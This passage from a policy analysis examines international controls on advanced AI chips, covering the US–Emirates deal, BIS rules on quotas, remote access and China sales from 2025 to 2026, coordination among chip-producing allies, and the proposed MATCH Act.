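The United Arab Emirates got much more specific terms by negotiating alone. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a partnership under which the United States would support a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt site. The centre had to meet American security standards, and the Emirates promised investment in the United States. According to Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news service, they also agreed to set up a joint working group within 30 days. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint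 Meeting* (2026) reports that the group met in March 2026 to discuss how the Emirates were applying export controls, and that the American side tied continued access to "demonstrable security compliance".

On 10 July the United States moved the Emirates into A:5, its group of close export-control partners, but kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips. It then exempted the Emirati company G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies building in the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Other Emirati buyers still need a licence, although the rule provides for a favourable review of the state-backed investment fund MGX. The exemptions therefore apply to particular companies, whereas Trager and colleagues' proposal would have the whole country pass or fail.

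The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or had their approval renewed. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control experts were baffled by the condition that the companies become American, which they had never seen before. Meeting it might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring the companies.

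Much of what the Emirates offered in return was unrelated to securing chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department justified the July rule by citing the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, worth more than $1 trillion. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the partnership a global benchmark. Few other governments could meet that benchmark, since few have that much to invest or host American military bases.

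The deal also makes an agency like Belfield's harder to establish. Belfield expected the Emirates to resent being denied chips until they regulated advanced AI. Instead, their leading companies now buy the best American chips without a licence, so an international agency could offer them little more, except perhaps access that does not expire.

### Small club, bilateral deals or open treaty

| Form | Members | What members gain | Who decides | Treatment of outsiders |
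|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | producing states first, then any compliant state | large purchases of leading chips | an international agency assesses states, exporters act on the result | no large purchases |
| Jurisdictional certification | any certified state | trade with other certified states | an international organisation | import bans, possibly no specialised hardware |
| Chips for Peace | the United States and allies | common safety rules that outsiders cannot undercut | the members | controls on inputs, but a share of the benefits |
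| 2025 draft treaty | the United States and China, then nearly all states | assurance that rivals have stopped | a small Executive Council | presumed denial, sanctions |
| Pax Silica | the United States and 20 partners | cooperation and a vague promise of access | each government | nothing specified |
| US–Emirates deal | two states | chips for one side, investment and political support for the other | the United States | no change |

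A club of producing states needs the fewest signatures. The five places with indispensable firms could deny leading chips to almost anyone if they followed the same rule, and five governments can revise a threshold faster than fifty. A club can also include Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state and which cannot join United Nations bodies. An open treaty would need a category under which Taiwan could join, as the World Trade Organization created by admitting it as a "separate customs territory", or it would leave out the most important manufacturing site in the supply chain.

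The club's weakness is that diversion happens mostly outside it. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates make none of the leading chips, yet the club would depend on their customs officers and company registers. It would have to offer these states something in return for their help.

Bilateral deals can be made quickly and fitted to each country, but they multiply. Five producing states that each negotiated with twenty buyers would need a hundred agreements. The United States can avoid most of these because its foreign direct product rule already covers nearly all advanced chips. It would still have twenty sets of terms, though, and a company refused chips in one country could set up in the country with the loosest terms. Each government would also ask for the best terms that any other had received. Deals could avoid this by sharing a minimum standard on customer checks and re-exports,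 so that governments negotiated only the number of chips and the political favours. The United States has published no such standard.

An open treaty would close more gaps, because a barred buyer has fewer places to buy chips when most states apply the same rule. But states that oppose the controls could also join and then block them, as Russia has reportedly done in the Wassenaar Arrangement. EU governments responded by accepting commitments among themselves, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). They added very fast chips to their common list in 2025 and some slower chips designed for data centres in November 2026. National authorities still decide on each licence, so two EU countries can apply the same list but treat the same buyer differently.

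Scher and colleagues try to avoid deadlock by combining wide membership with a very small council that can change the rules. This would be faster than requiring consensus, but most members would have to obey rules they had little part in making.

The forms can also be used in sequence. A producers' club could agree on a rule, admit hub states through bilateral deals that include the rule, and write it into a treaty once enough states apply it. Belfield's phases broadly follow this order. The order matters because the club loses bargaining power with every buyer that gets unconditional access first.

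### The division into haves and have-nots

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, which many governments have called unjust. Belfield expects the same complaint about chips. A few rich countries would decide who may own a technology that every economy wants, and companies based in those countries would profit. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, already calls the participants in Pax Silica an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain. China has an obvious interest in making this argument, but governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's could find it persuasive if they suddenly needed licences for chips.

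Belfield replies that, because access under the Secure Chips Agreement is conditional, an excluded state could adopt the safeguards, pass inspection and buy chips, whereas a state under an ordinary embargo can do nothing to change its position. The producing states would have to apply the safeguards too, which makes the agreement formally more equal than the nuclear treaty. In practice, the agency could hardly punish the United States. Taiwan and South Korea could in theory withhold chips and memory from American companies, but both rely on the United States for their defence.

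The reply is convincing only if a state knows in advance what it must do and can count on access once it has done it. American policy in 2026 met neither condition. G42 does not know what becoming an American company involves, and a licence requirement for Singapore took effect four days after Singapore signed a joint declaration. An agency with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and some right of appeal would resolve much of the complaint. It would also deprive Washington of a bargaining tool it has used to obtain investment and help against Iran, which may be why no American government has proposed such an agency.

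China may have no way to join such an agreement. The American controls aim to slow China's military, and better safety tests in Chinese laboratories would not remove American concerns about it. Belfield suggests that China could regain access to chips if others could verify its assurances, but expects that China would probably not belong to the verifying agency.

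## Setting a common rule for who may buy chips

Members of a chip agreement must decide together which chips to control, which buyers to bar, how many chips other buyers may have, and whether renting a chip counts as acquiring one. The United States has addressed these questions in three rules since January 2025. A common rule would probably start from the text of those rules, because American law already covers nearly all advanced chips.

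### Which chips to control

Any performance threshold tempts designers to build a chip just below it. Nvidia did so under the 2022 rules by slowing the links between its chips, and BIS responded with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the resulting limits:

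| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | any |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, the next class | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Density matters because buyers can combine small chips. A designer could divide a chip with a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres into four chips, each with a TPP of 2,000. Each would be far below 4,800 but would keep the original's density of 10, so it would stay in the top class.

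Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the limit of 2,400. The chip has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the other limit of 3.2. The H20 was in neither class, yet its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

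Regulators can also keep some discretion over chips near the control threshold. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a notification procedure for some of these chips in 2023. Under the version in its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), exporters must notify BIS 25 days before shipping them to China. The exporter must report the chip's total processing performance, performance density and memory bandwidth, and whether the buyer will put it in a computing cluster.

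In January 2026 BIS published a rule with easier terms for China that cover only chips already on sale in the United States at the time, so a designer cannot qualify by creating a new chip that fits under the ceiling of 21,000 TPP. The ceiling seems to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which is 81 below the ceiling.

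A common rule based on a formula would apply automatically to every chip designer in every member state. A list of approved products would be harder to get around, but members would have to agree on each addition, as CoCom's members did.

### The quotas of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, was the most ambitious attempt to decide how many chips each country could have. It divided countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain and the Netherlands, could buy chips without a numerical limit. Buyers in China and the other arms-embargoed countries could expect a refusal. All other countries were in the middle group, where the following limits applied.

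| Limit in the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country's total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same total after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, by the end of the period | about 5 billion | 320,000 |

Governments could double their country's quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Small orders and approved companies' chips did not count towards the quota. The quota therefore limited buyers that BIS had not examined in advance, and a country could exceed it by far if it attracted approved companies.

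BIS also planned to give large cloud companies from the first group a single worldwide approval, with limits on where they put their chips. Such a company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in first-group countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 across the middle group, spread over at least four countries.

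American partners and allies protested against the rule, as did industry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group. Poland and Portugal were not, although most goods move freely between them and Germany, which was. When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it argued that giving dozens of countries second-tier status would have damaged relations with them. The quotas made this worse, because India had the same one as Iceland. Quotas that took account of population or planned data centres would have been easier to defend, and so would a published test for joining the first group.

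Companies also objected to worldwide paperwork for low-risk sales, and warned that countries with a quota on American chips would turn to Chinese ones. This warning was weak in the short term, since Huawei could barely meet demand in China, but stronger over ten years, because a government planning its data centres might not want to depend on a supplier that could cap its purchases.

The quotas had one advantage over later rules, in that they would have limited how many chips could be diverted through a badly policed hub. Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion to China in 2025, 480,000 H100-equivalents, is almost ten times what unvetted buyers in one country could have bought in three years. A smuggler could have set up several companies to use the small-order limit repeatedly, though BIS required sellers to ship such orders directly to the final recipient.

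### The conditions for China of January 2026

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again tied chip sales to a quantity, this time for China. BIS reviews applications to export the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case only if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers may receive up to 500,000. BIS applies the limit to each product separately and sets no ceiling on computing power, so the number of chips China may buy rises with American sales. The limit therefore does not keep China below the amount of computing power needed for a particular military use.

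To protect American buyers, the exports must also not delay any order from a customer in the United States or use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for American users. The capacity condition is hard to check because it depends on what TSMC would have made instead.

Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory there must test at least a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. Because the tests take place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must pass through it on their way to China, which gives American officials a chance to count them. The tests confirm what the chips can do but do not track where they go next.

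After delivery, BIS relies on the Chinese buyer, which must screen its customers, secure its building and prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter must also name any remote users that are in, or have their ultimate parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. American investigators can do little inside China, so these promises are much harder to verify than the test results.

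The easier terms apply only to chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. BIS probably favours direct shipments because they are easier to test and count, and because it could not enforce the 50% limit if some chips arrived through other countries.

### The countries and companies covered since November 2026

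The November 2026 rule returned to controlling sales by destination. Accounts of its date differ because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took several days to issue it. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November and credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and it was published and took effect on 19 November.

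The transition periods run from 19 November. Shipments already on their way could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days, by 19 December. Data centres already renting significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and having applied for one is not enough. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that companies must comply in the meantime.

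BIS reviews licences for the five newly listed countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) case by case. It considers how good each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement.

The licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which is often listed with these five, comes from the separate rule of July 2026, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. BIS presumes approval for Emirati buyers that still need a licence and for buyers in country groups D:1 and D:4, which it lists because of older concerns about national security and missile technology. Singapore's buyers thus face a less favourable review than buyers in many countries that have needed licences since 2023.

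American companies are exempt in the five countries. Three buyers with neighbouring data centres in Malaysia would get very different treatment:

| Buyer in Malaysia | Licence | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Company with an American parent | not needed if the seller reports to BIS | none |
| Malaysian company | needed | case by case |
| Company with a Chinese parent | needed | presumption of denial |

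The seller must report exempt sales every month. According to National Law Review, each report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. BIS would see from these reports when an American company's subsidiary buys far more chips than its data centre can hold.

Customs officers can easily apply a destination test because the destination is on the shipping papers, but the test burdens every honest company in the destination country. A headquarters test avoids that burden, but it requires the seller to know who owns the buyer, and a company can move its headquarters or hide its owners. The November 2026 rule uses both tests and also expects data centres to check for direct or indirect "ownership or control". BIS said it chose this wording to guard against restructurings and spin-offs, but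 it did not specify the percentage at which a minority stake becomes control.

### When renting counts

The November 2026 rule's limit on renting to companies from China, Macau and other D:5 countries is 12 million TPP. Nvidia's published performance gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

or 95 servers with eight chips each. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s would also exceed it. The B300 counts for half as much again as the B200 because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which is mostly useful for running finished models. A customer who rents B300s for training therefore reaches the limit with less useful computing power.

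The threshold is less than half the small-order limit of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the control by dividing one cluster between two sites. But BIS counts unlinked data centres separately, so a Chinese company could rent from several unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at each. Capacity split this way would be of little use for training one large model, which requires chips to work closely together, but it could be enough for answering users' requests.

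BIS also applies an older restriction, which since November 2023 has required sellers to get a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now interprets this to include chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company uses more than half of the centre's computing power. The two tests cover different cases. The following examples assume a single Chinese customer and no links to other data centres.

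| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | Over 12 million TPP | Over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | no | yes |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | yes | yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | no | no |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | yes | no |

The exemption for American companies in the five countries does not cover renting out chips. WilmerHale notes that American operators need a licence for their foreign data centres, as other operators do. The new control does not apply to data centres in the United States, because their chips are not exported. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent chips in Virginia that it cannot rent in Johor.

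Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The control also covers indirect access, for example when a Singaporean firm rents the chips and trains a model on them for a Chinese firm. It continues after delivery, so an operator that first rents to Japanese customers needs permission to switch to Chinese ones.

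BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for online shops and social networks. The data centre must provide the exempted computing power for that purpose alone, the seller must notify BIS, and the system may not generate text, images, audio, video or software. The exception spares a large legitimate business, but a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, so someone would have to check what the customer runs on it.

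Existing data centres need a licence if they provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term that BIS did not define. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies.

### How unclear wording opened gaps

For about a year, exporters could doubt whether they needed a licence to sell the most powerful chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. Nobody had decided to allow such sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the doubt arose from the way the bureau had moved a paragraph.

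The licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent dates from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule later required licences for the top class of chips worldwide, so its drafters moved the older requirement for those chips into the new worldwide provision. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. This made it unclear whether BIS would still enforce the older requirement for the most powerful chips, since it was now part of a provision that BIS had mostly stopped enforcing. The drafters had not moved the requirement for weaker chips, so it was not in doubt.

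On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement had applied all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says this closed an ambiguity created when the rule was abandoned. Until then, a cautious seller would have refused a Chinese subsidiary's order, but the buyer needed only one seller willing to accept it, who could claim to be within the law. The ambiguity therefore rewarded less careful companies. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

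The phrase "for an entity" caused a similar problem with renting. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies built data centres in Southeast Asia on that understanding. In November 2026 BIS declared that the 2023 wording had never been limited to companies that received the chips themselves. Holland & Knight reports that BIS also advised violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these earlier data centres contestable.

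Both gaps arose under one government with one legal text, and five producing states, each with its own translation and courts, would produce more of them. An agreement would need to define "parent", "control" and "for" in its own text, and to name a body that can answer exporters' questions within weeks and whose answers bind every member.

### What other producing states would have to copy

The list of chips is the easiest part of a common rule to set. The producing states could adopt the American formula and limits, provided they all made any later changes on the same day. If the United States lowered its limit and South Korea raised its own three months later, buyers could place orders in Korea during those months and until Korea corrected its limit.

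They would also need to test buyers by the location of their headquarters and ultimate parent. If one producing state considered only where the buyer itself was located, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy chips there. The American foreign direct product rule would still forbid most such sales, but the United States would be enforcing its law against a seller whose own government considered the sale legal.

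Other parts of the American rules would fail if every state copied them word for word, because they favour American companies. Suppose each state exempted only its own firms in Malaysia. A Japanese cloud company there would need a licence for American chips, and an American cloud company would need one for Japanese chips, although neither is a likely smuggler. A common rule would have to exempt companies from all member states, accept laboratories in any of them, and measure sales to China against sales to all members. Counting sales to all members would allow China more chips under the 50% limit, so members might want a lower percentage.

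Numerical limits work only if members combine their sales figures. If two suppliers each ignored the other's chips, a data centre could rent out 11 million TPP of each supplier's chips to Chinese customers and remain below both thresholds. The members would need a shared register of sales, and the monthly American reports already provide a usable format. Companies would probably resist, since the register would show their competitors' governments who their customers are and how much each one buys.

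Rules on renting chips would be the hardest part to copy. BIS's authority to regulate renting is uncertain, and other governments may need new laws before they can regulate a service that a foreign data centre provides to a foreign customer. They could avoid some of these legal problems by writing limits on remote use into each export licence, which the buyer would accept as a condition of the sale, as the United States did with supercomputers in the 1990s. This works only where the sale needs a licence, so members would have to require one for sales to any country with a large rental business.

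Even under identical rules, one government could approve a buyer that another refuses if the rules call for decisions "case by case." To prevent this, members would have to promise not to approve a sale that another member has refused unless the two first agree on it, which goes further than what members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have promised.

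## Bringing producing states into an agreement

A producing state that stays outside an agreement can sell to the buyers that members refuse. This is a free-rider problem, because every state that fears a barred buyer benefits when others refuse to supply it, but only the states that refuse lose the sales.

### The free-rider problem in numbers

Suppose that states A and B can each supply a barred buyer. The numbers are invented and stand for billions of dollars a year. If both states sell, each earns 5. If only one sells, it earns 8. Chips from either state make the buyer more dangerous, and A values the harm to its own security at 20, while B values its own at 6. Subtracting the harm from the earnings gives these results:

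| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −20; B: 8 − 6 = 2 |
| A sells | A: 8 − 20 = −12; B: −6 | A: 5 − 20 = −15; B: 5 − 6 = −1 |

B does better by selling whether or not A sells. A expects this and sells too, because it then gets −15 instead of −20. Both states end up worse off than if neither had sold.

An inducement can change B's decision only if it is worth more than 2 a year to B when A refuses, or more than 5 a year when A sells. The next table shows B's result from refusing, then from selling, under various inducements.

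| Inducement | Assumed effect on B | If A refuses | If A sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 or 2 | −6 or −1 |
| Shared threat assessment | values the harm at 9 instead of 6 | 0 or −1 | −9 or −4 |
| Assured access to chips and machines | gains 4 by refusing | 4 or 2 | −2 or −1 |
| Compensation for lost sales | gains 3 by refusing | 3 or 2 | −3 or −1 |
| Better trade terms | gains 1 by refusing | 1 or 2 | −5 or −1 |
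| Threat of the foreign direct product rule | loses 6 by selling | 0 or −4 | −6 or −7 |

With these numbers, persuasion, access and compensation each work, but only if A also refuses to sell. The trade terms are too small to work alone. The threat works even if A sells, although A could hardly punish B for sales it was making itself. The United States weakened its position in this way when it approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) similarly argues that reports of division within the Trump administration over exporting Nvidia's H20 made allies less certain that the United States would stick to its own restrictions.

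Park mainly argues that Washington must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allied economies. In the example, B gives up sales worth 8 but also gains security, so compensation of just over 2 is enough. A could afford this, since it is better off by 15 when neither sells than when both do. But B has a reason to play down its fear of the buyer to be paid more. The payment also has to reach the company that loses the sales, since the security gain is spread across the whole country.

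The tables cover a single year. If A discovers B's sales after a year and starts selling too, B earns 2 in the first year and loses 1 in each later year. After four years, B is worse off than if it had always refused (2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1). Members are therefore more likely to keep to an agreement if they expect it to last and can quickly detect each other's sales.

Producing states differ in how easily foreign competitors could replace their sales. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers, so if only one of the two countries restricted sales, the other's companies could take its customers. The Dutch company ASML has no rival for its most advanced machines, so no other supplier can take the orders if the Netherlands refuses to sell them. The Dutch worry less about competitors than about the lost income and Chinese companies learning to build their own machines.

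### The Dutch and Japanese alignment of 2023

The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. The United States could not block their sale under its own law because they contained too few American parts. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the partisan American newsletter amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse.

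Chinese companies could still buy ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines and a wide range of Japanese equipment. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022 without first getting its allies to do the same. An American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding but did not publish its terms. Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, describes it as informal in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026). Park writes that some Japanese politicians and business leaders feared provoking the Chinese government and hurting companies that relied on Chinese customers.

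Japan and the Netherlands announced plans for export controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's best deep-ultraviolet machines in September. Neither government presented its rules as aimed at China, and Japan preferred to let Washington take the lead in public.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, examined the results in early 2025 in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*. It quotes testimony by Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, who identified three gaps:

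- Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips, which Americans could not do without a licence.
- Neither country restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, as the American Entity List does.
- Neither restricted supplies to Chinese companies that were building chipmaking machines of their own.

The countries could also apply similar licence requirements differently. The United States generally presumed it would refuse a licence, but Reuters reported that Japan would not start from that presumption.

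The months between announcement and enforcement gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. They imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis cited by CSIS. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. Members of a future agreement could avoid this by announcing their rules on the day they take effect, though parliaments and companies would have less chance to object.

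Chinese companies kept buying from ASML after the rules took effect, and their share of its equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Some of these make ordinary chips for cars and household electronics, but SMIC uses others to make Huawei's AI processors. The alignment therefore kept the most advanced machines out of China, but Chinese companies could still buy many of the next most advanced ones.

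### What allied law permits

CSIS compared the legal powers of the United States with those of its allies. In early 2025, the main differences were as follows.

| Kind of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of goods | yes, including rules for China alone | yes, but rarely aimed at one country |
| Named buyers | Entity List | none in the European Union, which has to use sanctions; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
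| Uses of goods | includes making advanced chips in China | mainly weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Work by citizens and companies | includes helping China make advanced chips | under export-control law, only weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made abroad | foreign direct product rule | no real equivalent |

Allies can control chips and machines despite these gaps. The Netherlands acted under Article 9 of the EU's export-control regulation, which lets a member state control additional goods on its own for reasons of public security. Japan used its 1949 foreign trade law. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain the allies' slower response, and that their willingness to act and enforcement capacity also matter.

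Controls that cover only exports can fail even when companies obey them. In 2019 Japan began requiring licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, where the licence requirement did not apply. An agreement on AI chips would have to cover goods that a member's companies make abroad, or a member could keep its promises while its companies moved restricted production elsewhere.

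In the European Union, one country's controls can also help others to act, because once the European Commission publishes a member state's national control list, other member states may require licences for the goods on it. According to Rogowsky, Dutch officials wanted a wider European approach because they were anxious that the Netherlands would be the only EU country China could retaliate against. CSIS quotes a Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands warning that closer alignment with Washington would "not be without consequences".

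### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's memory companies rely on American equipment and run large factories in China, so both governments can put pressure on them. Rogowsky reports that the South Korean government has complained about the uncertainty caused by sudden changes in American rules, including exceptions that the US government granted and later reversed.

South Korea can restrict sales to named buyers, but CSIS found this power more limited than its American equivalent. South Korea's government has been more willing to act when its industry's lead was at stake. It has repeatedly used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China, even when it saw no direct military risk.

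Since December 2024, American law has restricted South Korean high-bandwidth memory even when companies ship it directly from South Korea to China. CSIS notes that the United States might exempt South Korea if it adopted equivalent controls. South Korean companies already lose these sales under American law, so a South Korean rule would cost them little more revenue and could move licensing decisions from Washington to Seoul. The exemption is less attractive if the South Korean government expects Washington to enforce the American rule weakly, because South Korea's equivalent controls might then be stricter in practice.

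Taiwan has the least to gain from undercutting the United States, because TSMC earns most of its AI revenue from American customers and Taiwan depends on American military support against China. CSIS found that no ally has controls on advanced chips that cover the whole of China, though Taiwan is a partial exception. Other Taiwanese laws restrict its citizens and companies from helping China's chip industry. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of foreign entities that exporters need a permit to supply.

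These controls did not exist in the same form when TSMC unknowingly made dies for Huawei, and a permit requirement for Huawei would not by itself catch an order placed by another company. Taiwan would therefore contribute to an agreement mainly through better checks on TSMC's customers.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon require the American government to impose controls on allied toolmakers if negotiation fails. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act covers machines and parts that China cannot make in comparable quality and quantity. The version that Congressman Michael Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill in June sets out these steps:

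1. American officials begin negotiating with allied suppliers as soon as the act becomes law. Within 90 days, they identify the equipment and the Chinese factories that need controls.
2. Within 120 days, they report to Congress on the negotiations and on any further incentives that the allies need.
3. Within 240 days, they either certify that every allied supplier has adopted the controls or list those that have not. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
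4. The Commerce Department then imposes American controls on equipment from the countries on the list.
5. It may lift those controls once a country has adopted its own, and must restore them if the country later weakens its rules or grants licences too freely.

An ally's controls need only have "the same practical effect" as American ones, so the Netherlands could keep its own licensing system as long as it refused the same sales. The bill also exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which would spare South Korea's memory makers some of the damage. All of these provisions expire after five years.

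The Senate version has a shorter deadline of 150 days, which can be extended by up to 90, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Allies would thus have at most 240 days, compared with 300 under the House version.

In early December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include MATCH in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill also included two bills on chips: the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips.

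Congress has not passed the package, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Negotiators have already softened MATCH's provisions on servicing, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would no longer be banned outright from doing so.

### What pressure has obtained

The threat of American jurisdiction has worked best when allies could avoid it by imposing their own controls. The United States previously licensed exports of two older ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government would take over this licensing because it had updated its own rules. Three months later, the United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its new rule on foreign-made equipment. Both governments kept control of their companies' exports, and the United States got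 restrictions close to its own.

The newsletter amuse on X argues that MATCH would spoil this kind of bargain, because a president can now accept partial alignment in return for something else, whereas Congress would fix both the deadline and the result. But a fixed deadline could also help. An ally that expects Washington to keep negotiating can delay for years while its companies sell, and a threat is easier to believe when officials must carry it out.

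The Dutch reaction suggests that the threat has limits. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing in November 2026 that the government was focused on stopping MATCH from passing. The trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands would "not be told what to do" (Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič also objected, saying allies should agree on controls instead of having them imposed (Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*).

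Some of this is bargaining, and the Netherlands has restricted ASML before despite the loss of sales. But European governments are also considering countermeasures. Jetten pointed out that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe. A government that feels coerced could adopt the required rules and then enforce them weakly. Under Baumgartner's version, the United States would respond by restoring its own controls, but would first need evidence of weak enforcement.

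Much of the resistance comes from the potential loss of sales, which IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts at up to $9 billion. The bill asks officials to identify further incentives but provides no compensation, so it would do little of what Park recommends. Congress also seems unlikely to approve a payment to ASML, since American toolmakers have lost Chinese sales too. More plausible incentives are joint research funding, more orders from new American chip factories, or a lasting promise that the United States will leave licensing to the Dutch government.

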